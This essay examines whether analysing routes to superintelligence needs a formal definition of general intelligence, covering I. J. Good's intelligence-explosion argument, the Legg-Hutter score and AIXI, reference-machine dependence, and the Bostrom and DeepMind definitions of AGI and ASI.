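# Does analysing the routes to superintelligence require a formal definition of general intelligence?

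## What a forecast of routes to superintelligence has to define

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system, or group of systems, far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. A route, or "pathway", is a course of technical development that could lead to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four routes: scaling up AGI, finding a new paradigm to replace current methods, combining very many AI agents into a collective, and letting AI improve the research that produces better AI.

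These are working definitions, because the field has no agreed formal definition of general intelligence and people use "AGI" to mean quite different things. The earliest definition in *AGI*, an overview by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, comes from a 1997 paper on international security. It covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition, AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these three definitions and fail the other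 two.

The term "AGI" is confusing partly because it conflates how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Because those models were general, some researchers say that AGI arrived with them. Here, "AGI" requires both breadth and roughly human ability.

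### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most arguments about superintelligence derive from two paragraphs by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

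Good does not explain why a machine that designs better than humans should be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument. The machine can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design, and humans designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

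Good thought that clever people were overlooking this. He gave the example of B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, spending twice as much would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

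Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on his definition. His phrase "all the intellectual activities" includes designing machines. A machine that beat everyone at everything except designing machines would not meet the definition and would not start an explosion.

Good also had a particular route in mind, a very large artificial neural network whose parts would work in parallel and which would be trained by positive and negative reinforcement. He thought its artificial neurons might be linked by tiny radio transmitters. Apart from the transmitters, this forecast has held up well.

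### Formal definitions, coarse descriptions and thresholds

Forecasters can specify what they are forecasting in several ways. One is a formal definition, which uses mathematics to give every system a definite value, at least in principle. The best-known example is the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more.

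A coarse description of superintelligence can sort the clear cases, though it leaves borderline ones undecided. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, called a superintelligence an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This description excludes a chess program, which excels in only one field, without specifying how much smarter a superintelligence must be.

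A threshold is a stated condition that lets observers agree on whether a milestone has been reached. Researchers have proposed the coffee test as one threshold for AGI, in which a robot must go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the coffee and figuring out what the buttons on the machine do.

The most exact of these definitions isn't necessarily the best. A formal score can be exact even if nobody can compute it for a real system, and a threshold can be easy to check but have little to do with intelligence. Good's 1976 prediction about chess is an example of the second problem. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recounts that he wrote that a chess program of Grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultraintelligence. Chess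 programs overtook the best human players around the end of the 1990s, but in 2013 AGI still seemed several decades away to MIRI.

Exactness is only one of the four criteria for a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The others are similarity to the notion people started with, fruitfulness and simplicity. The $100 billion test is simple, and it does well on exactness once there is agreement on what counts as profit. It does very badly on similarity, because a narrow system would pass if it sold well enough, while a brilliant one would struggle to pass if its makers gave it away.

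### Three jobs in one sentence

How precise a forecast's definition must be depends on what the definition is used for. For example, Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. His forecast uses the definition to identify the endpoint ("an ultraintelligent machine"), to specify the quantity that is supposed to grow (the "intelligence" in "intelligence explosion"), and to determine whether anyone has reached the endpoint by the given date.

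Naming the endpoint requires the least precise definition. Readers need to know what sort of machine Good meant well enough to tell it from a fast calculator or a strong chess program. A coarse description is enough for that, and for starting to ask which lines of research might lead there.

The growing quantity asks for much more, because "explosion" is a claim about amounts. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, without end. If the first successor is one unit better than its parent, the next half a unit better, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain is

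1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which never exceeds two units, however many generations go by. If every gain is one unit, the total grows without limit. Yet the ranking of the machines is the same in both cases, each better than the one before. A definition that only tells us which of two machines is the more intelligent therefore cannot tell an explosion from a plateau. For that, the sizes of the gaps have to mean something. (A plateau might still lie far above human level. A forecaster who cares only about reaching superintelligence, and not about how fast things move, can get by with less.)

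A writer can easily assume a measure of intelligence without noticing. Chalmers illustrates the explosion with a machine that, in two years of its own working time, produces a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. We can check the speed with a clock, but "10% more intelligent" has no meaning without a scale. Chalmers openly assumes that intelligence is a real thing and that one system can have more of it than another, and for the first part of the paper he simply supposes that a measure exists.

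Judging whether the endpoint has arrived requires a date and a precise definition of one point on the scale. The closer the nearest candidate comes to that point, the more precise the definition has to be. No machine was anywhere near Good's definition when his deadline passed, so his forecast was clearly wrong even without an exact threshold. The forecast by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge may be harder to judge. In 1993 he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. That window is still open, and the candidates are no longer remote. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent, Musser pointed out that by some older definitions it had been here for several years, and that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

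### The case for defining first

Many researchers think that it is impossible to forecast something that has not been defined. In a reply published in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI association, said he did not think anyone could answer when human-level AI would come, because he did not accept human-level AI as a meaningful notion. The AI scientists William Uther and Alan Bundy said much the same.

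A serious argument for these answers is that a forecast needs a defined subject, and "human-level" does not provide one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much to set a standard, and that there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed budget of time and tools for comparing performances. If human level is undefined, so is "far above human level". The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems require different abilities, and these abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. If Gopnik is right, there is no single quantity that Good's machines could gain more of.

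According to this argument, such a forecast also cannot be wrong, because its author can always pick the interpretation that fits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) holds that current definitions of AGI can be applied to the same system to get either "yes" or "no". Its example is the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted, so more evidence about the model could not have settled the dispute. Differences in definition also account for much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, though it allows that real empirical disputes remain.

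In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that fears of superintelligence rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition. He considers computer science's technical notion of a problem's hardness a better basis for working out what AI can and cannot do.

The charge that a forecast without a formal definition cannot be wrong is too strong, since Good's forecast was wrong. The charge is serious for dated forecasts whose candidate systems fall near the border of what counts as superintelligence, and more serious for claims about how fast intelligence will grow.

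### The case for starting without a definition

The opposing view is that researchers normally begin with clear cases and define their terms later, often at the very end. MIRI cites Bertrand Russell, who held that one cannot start with anything precise and has to achieve precision along the way. Mathematicians worked with numbers for millennia before set theory properly defined them in the twentieth century. The square root of minus one shortened their work and gave correct results, so they used it for about two hundred years before they found out what it meant.

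Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, make the same argument in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that lets people walk on the moon and design drugs, while chimpanzees do neither. Nobody yet understands that difference well, but people made fire before they understood combustion, and a forest fire can burn people who know no chemistry. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the same site, they imagine asking a physicist what an engine is. The physicist might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and to a rock as a counterexample, and only when pressed say that engines turn other forms of energy into motion.

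Another reason to wait is that an early definition may build in a mistake. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues, leading AI scientists of the time, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. If the field had then defined intelligence as the ability to play chess, its definition would have been precise but wrong.

The forest fire comparison shows that something can be real and dangerous before anyone defines it, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict when the fire will start or how fast it will spread. MIRI's other example, the self-driving car, is more relevant. Engineers have worked on such cars since the 1930s without settling whether a car would count as self-driving if it followed a buried cable or needed every turn programmed in advance. Although they lacked a definition of the goal, they had measurements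 all along, such as accident rates and the share of a trip that a car completed unassisted (98.2% for a car that crossed the United States in 1995). MIRI also concedes that a term that carries no information is useless, and proposes a working definition of its own.

### The order of work

Anyone making or judging an analysis of the routes to superintelligence can start by choosing a specification that suits its purpose and saying whose it is. A coarse description is enough to name the endpoint, but a claim about explosive growth needs a quantity. If the forecast gives dates, the next step is to set a threshold in advance that people could apply in the same way even if they disagree about intelligence.

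The next step, and the easiest for forecasters to skip, is to run the analysis again under a rival definition. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from superintelligence because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and ask whether it outperforms large groups of human experts. If a forecaster expects the first breakthrough to come from a vast population of AI agents organised like a research institute, that population could well be superintelligence under the DeepMind definition. Under Bostrom's, it might only be an extremely good company, unless the agents together amount to an intellect, and a different route might then reach superintelligence first.

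## Using a formal measure of intelligence

The Legg-Hutter score is one candidate for the quantity that would grow in an intelligence explosion. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals across "a wide range of environments", and then turned that idea into a formula piece by piece.

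### The terms of the score

At each turn the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are badly biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

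A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history of the game. The environment, written μ, is a rule that likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The definition of a policy is the same whether a program or a person pressing keys produces it.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. Over a long future, we have to decide how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly settles for 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 per round. The first is far ahead after 100 rounds, but the second is ahead by round 1,000. To avoid a separate parameter for this, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment therefore fixes how much early and late rewards are worth, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

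Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer program could work out. As far as current physics shows, that includes our universe. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but no intelligence test would accept that answer.

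To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on some fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost never has a short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ). The full score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

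Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the computable environments.

Narrow systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, score badly. Deep Blue earned a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, because that learner can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The score also ranks systems that fall short of superintelligence, which a coarse description does not.

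### A toy calculation

Suppose there are only three environments: the coin game, a maze and a card game. On the first reference machine their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A is excellent at the coin game and poor at the others, while agent B is mediocre at the coin game and good at the others.

| Environment | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
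|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Card game | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On the first machine B is the more intelligent agent:

A: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.2) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.525

B: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.8) = 0.55

The second machine needs one more bit to describe the maze. The agents and the games are exactly as before, but now A leads:

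A: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.2) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.50

B: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.8) = 0.45

The ranking changes because each agent is better at something. B leads only if the combined weight of the maze and the card game is more than two-thirds that of the coin game. An agent that outscored both agents at all three games would rank first on any machine. The choice of machine therefore matters most for systems with uneven abilities, such as today's AI systems, which are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.

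### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Hutter defined AIXI some years before the score, which grew out of it. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with a probability that halves for each additional bit of complexity. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then works through the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when the information gained is likely to bring more reward than exploring loses.

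Since AIXI maximises the same weighted average that the score measures, no agent can beat it on that average, but it can still lose in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Answering "Yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth round any intelligent player is saying "Yes" every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "No" and live. The score rewards the choice that was best on the evidence, averaged over all the environments in which a player might see that evidence.

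A formal measure gives a forecaster a continuum of intelligence with AIXI as its upper bound. Human level is not a special point on this continuum, which Genewein and colleagues use to justify defining AGI and ASI only loosely. The one natural landmark lower down is purely random behaviour. *Universal Intelligence* gives it a low score, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a suitably symmetric weighting puts it at exactly 1/2.

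AIXI's score is the upper bound, and no program can match it because AIXI is incomputable. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that programs can come as close as we like. A program could store AIXI's choices for every possible history up to some point in a table, and if the table is long enough, later rewards hardly affect the score. Nobody has a way to fill in such a table, and neither the bound nor the proof shows how hard it would be to build a program that scores nearly as high.

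### Faster thinking and better thinking

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, Hutter (2012) argues that we have to define intelligence before we can ask whether it will explode. He agrees with most of what Chalmers wrote, but objects that Chalmers avoided a proper definition and that without one it isn't clear what anyone would see during an explosion.

Hutter imagines a society of software people living in a virtual world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the whole virtual world speeds up evenly, its inhabitants notice only that the outside universe seems to slow down. Human observers can follow the inhabitants for a while by replaying recordings in slow motion. Eventually the observers can't keep up, and what they see may look like random noise, as perfectly compressed information does. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither side experiences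 one.

Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's version of an argument by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory behind AIXI. In it, computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time, so the next doublings take two years, then one year, then six months. The infinite series fits into four years, though physical limits would stop it well before then. This is certainly an explosion of speed, but it takes a further argument to show that the AIs get any smarter.

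The Legg-Hutter score separates an agent's speed from the quality of its actions. A policy is a rule that goes from histories to actions, and in the formal set-up the environment waits for the agent's move. Running the same program on a computer a thousand times faster therefore changes neither the policy nor the score. Extra computing power raises the score only when it changes what the agent does, as when a chess program uses it to search more moves ahead and plays better. For any trend in computing power, it is therefore useful for a forecaster to ask how much of the power will go into doing the same things sooner and how much into doing better things.

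A drawback of this separation is that a feasible program and an impossibly large lookup table can get the same score. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and critics might say that such a machine could score highly without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how inefficient an agent is, provided it succeeds across a wide range of environments. That's a fair answer for a definition, but a forecaster has to care about efficiency because the cost of running a system determines whether anyone can build it.

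Hutter also asks how an upper bound on intelligence would affect an intelligence explosion. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, nobody could be more intelligent than a player with a perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer can search the whole game, so programs can only get closer to it. If perfect play counts as intelligence 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t, progress is steady and stops at 1. If we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − t) instead, the best program rates 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and the rating goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The second scale ranks the programs in the same order but produces a "singularity". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the reverse example, in which exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

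Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. But he isn't certain that small differences are unimportant. In a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race. On the formal measure, a gap of 0.01 means 0.01 more expected reward, averaged over the weighted environments. It doesn't show how much power over the real world that extra reward would bring, which is usually what worries people who fear an explosion.

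### The numbers that nobody has

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly, because it depends on the complexity of each environment, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can find that program, partly because no general method can tell whether a candidate program will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", and says that building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward.

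In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter defend an incomputable definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every kind, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests. They propose replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that also counts a program's running time. I think this defence justifies the definition as a concept, but a forecaster drawing a trend line needs actual values, and the computable version is a somewhat different quantity.

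The human score is also unknown. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, and most computable environments look nothing like that. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. Hutter later considered the opposite possibility, that humans might already be nearly optimal, since behaviour that once seemed irrational often turns out to be a sensible way to pursue some other goal. He doubted it but couldn't rule it out. Not knowing the human score is the most damaging gap for the analysis of superintelligence, because the distance between that score and the top of a bounded scale determines whether there is room for anything humans would recognise as an explosion.

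The definition of the score doesn't imply a rate of progress either. Researchers have designed algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. That would be evidence against a fast takeoff if superintelligence were built this way, but the leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody knows how their Legg-Hutter scores grow with computing power.

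The score also can't be used to choose between routes, because it depends only on behaviour. A scaled-up language model and a system built on a new paradigm get the same score if they act alike. The theory of AIXI, however, may bear on one route. AIXI combines universal prediction with planning, and a large model trained to predict text from the whole internet is, on one view, a rough approximation of the universal predictor. Genewein and colleagues take this as some reason to think that there is no theoretical barrier to reaching superintelligence with current methods plus planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models are still weak at continual learning and robust planning. Even if current methods could lead to superintelligence, another route may be quicker.

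### How much the reference machine matters

For Kolmogorov complexity alone, the choice of reference machine makes little difference. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In the score, though, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

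In pure prediction, a bad starting point does limited harm, because the data keep coming and eventually correct it. An agent is in a worse position because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and design a reference machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI on this machine does nothing for as long as the reward it expects from doing nothing is tolerable. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because nothing it observes while doing nothing is evidence against it.

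Dogma can make AIXI perform worse than chance. If the dogma is a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI sticks to it. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built for one machine can score almost as low as possible when another machine sets the weights, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score almost as high as possible on a machine chosen to suit it. In their simplest example, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there leads to either full reward or zero reward forever. That action determines whether the agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001.

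Nobody has managed to define a natural machine, so we can't rule out these contrived machines by requiring a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. We could accept only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but the choice of standard would still be arbitrary. This rule may not exclude dogmatic machines either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine whose dogma holds until expected reward drops to about 1/1,000 needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to include the dogma, but it can still be short if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing".

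A different remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. One such agent eventually performs well on average whichever machine is chosen, but only by trying actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. This remedy also fixes only the agent, and the scoring still depends on the machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. I wouldn't take the extreme cases as predictions about how real systems would rank, since it wouldn't be sensible to measure AI on a machine designed to reward inaction. But these cases show that the mathematics doesn't rule out a bad choice of machine. Anyone who says that one system has a higher Legg-Hutter score than another should say which machine they used, or show that the ranking holds when the machine changes.

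### Whether all computable worlds are relevant

Critics also ask why an average over all computable worlds should matter to people who live in one of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with some built-in knowledge of Earth do better on Earth than AIXI. For example, Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI, but do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments.

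The formula makes the problem worse than the car example suggests. An environment can add no more to the score than its own weight. If the shortest description of our world were 1,000 bits long, nothing an agent achieved here could change its score by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A system could transform the Earth and barely raise its score, unless the same abilities also helped it in simpler worlds. They probably would, since learning and planning are useful almost anywhere, but knowledge of human law or chemistry would add almost nothing.

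Genewein and colleagues reply to the car example that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained driving system would first give AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still do better on a narrow set of tasks, but as the tasks become broader, AIXI eventually outperforms it.

They suggest weighting only tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, and somebody would have to decide what interests humans. A softer option is to choose a reference machine that gives the relevant worlds short programs. The freedom to choose the machine, which troubled Leike and Hutter, then becomes useful because it lets us specify which worlds we care about. I think this is the best available reply, but it gives up much of the measure's original appeal. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure without human bias,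 and a forecaster who has good reasons to tune the machine towards human affairs still puts some of that bias back.

### Agents inside the world

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment from the outside, as a player does with a video game. It considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI. This is a serious limitation for analysing the route through large collectives of AI agents, where each agent deals mostly with other agents as capable as itself.

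*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. This requires a set of possible worlds that already contains agents reasoning about that same set. Adding policies one at a time doesn't produce such a set. If we add the second agent's policy to the possibilities that the first agent considers, the first agent's beliefs change, and so does its best policy. The second agent hadn't considered that new policy, and adding it to the second agent's possibilities changes the second agent's policy in turn. The paper constructs the set using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a universal predictor expects. The predictor itself averages over programs that can consult the oracle, so the definition is circular, but the paper's central proof shows that a consistent oracle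 of this kind exists.

These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and this can change what they do. Suppose two copies of one AI each have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard game theory, each should defect. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, which can give it a reason to cooperate. The preference for simple worlds supports this reasoning, because a world with two similar agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. A company that ran a million copies of one model would have a similar population of agents.

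Hutter had already doubted that adding more agents would be enough by itself. In his virtual world, using extra computing power to add inhabitants leaves each one as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he saw no clear reason to expect that to continue without limit. Researchers can use the embedded theory to describe such a society, but not yet to predict how well a real one would do. The theory's ideal agents are still incomputable, and their beliefs still depend on the reference machine. With the new oracle, they must all start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

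Dogmatic beliefs are a problem here too. An agent that wrongly expects disaster if it changes its behaviour never changes it, so it never learns that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of fixed, non-random policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is its best choice and nothing it sees disproves those beliefs. A collective of ideal reasoners could therefore get stuck in almost any pattern of behaviour, including one that leaves it less capable than a single good agent.

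## Describing superintelligence in coarse terms and comparing the routes to it

Most writers on superintelligence never use a formal score. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Like his 1998 description, this leaves the boundary of what counts as superintelligence vague.

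Bostrom described three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than other animals.

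A human mind running ten thousand times faster would be a speed superintelligence, but its Legg-Hutter score would stay the same. In 1998 Bostrom didn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. In 2014 he still didn't think that existing organisations qualified, but he allowed that a far more capable group would be a collective superintelligence.

Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The three can therefore share one name if the only question is what AI will eventually become. Comparing the routes requires distinguishing the three forms, because extra computing power most directly increases the speed and number of systems, while quality may depend on new ideas.

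### Generality without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend talking about intelligence without a definition, take the same view of generality. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare humans with falcons, which dive at 240 miles per hour, and sperm whales, which dive miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster than the falcons and deeper than the whales in machines they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Evolution can't have given people instincts for building rockets, so they must be able to build them because they can learn about things they weren't born understanding.

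This kind of generality comes in degrees. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could also learn to play excellent chess and Atari games, so they were more general than Deep Blue, but they couldn't fetch milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how generality works and can't quantify it.

They advise looking at how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. Suppose Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and even design the streets of another town. Alice would still score higher than Beth on a test that covered only Alice's usual trips.

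The advice is most useful when two systems are far apart. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child, because it had probably memorised a vast number of shallow patterns where a child would use deeper ones. They said that ChatGPT "feels" dumber than a human in some deep sense. Someone who disagreed would have had no accepted way to settle the question.

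Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case depends on such comparisons. By superintelligence they mean AI so much more intelligent than humans that no individual or real-world group of humans can compete with it in any practically important domain. They call this a very rough definition, but good enough for claims such as that AI will surpass humans at some point. That seems right for a claim about the direction of progress, but the definition doesn't help much with comparing routes. They say that closing the remaining gap might take a little more scale, one new algorithm or four of them, and that nobody knows which.

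### What DeepMind means by AGI and ASI

Genewein and colleagues do compare the routes, using definitions that are also informal but much more detailed. They define an AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current AI already is. An ASI has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. At a minimum, it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Such a group is comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would also work faster than the group, perhaps ten or more times faster. If the group has 20,000 members, the ASI has to beat 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

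People become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a standard based on human performance would keep rising if it didn't specify a date. With enough time, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. The standard rules this out by limiting them to ten years with 2010 technology, which isn't enough to build one.

Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it partly because it could lead people to conclude that humans would be obsolete, when humans would still be needed to get results that humans find worthwhile. A system that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between their AGI and their ASI. They see no need for finer distinctions.

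The DeepMind team concede that a contest between an ASI and the 2010 experts would be a completely impractical benchmark, and that people might not recognise an ASI if they were given one, especially if they used it only for mundane tasks. The definition describes an endpoint, but observers couldn't use it to agree that AI had got there.

The definition also compares an ASI only with people, so it doesn't specify what an ASI could do in absolute terms. A system might outperform every team of experts at research on ageing and still not find a cure. Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI wouldn't be omnipotent, and they list curing ageing and uploading human brains among the feats that nobody can be sure it could achieve. James Pethokoukis read this passage differently in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, a mostly sympathetic response in the newsletter Faster, Please!.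 He took its inclusion as a sign that they may well consider an ASI capable of such feats, and the definition is compatible with either view.

### A continuum instead of exact thresholds

Genewein and colleagues justify defining AGI and ASI loosely on the grounds that Legg-Hutter scores form a continuum. They think intuitive descriptions are enough, provided that an ASI scores significantly higher than an AGI.

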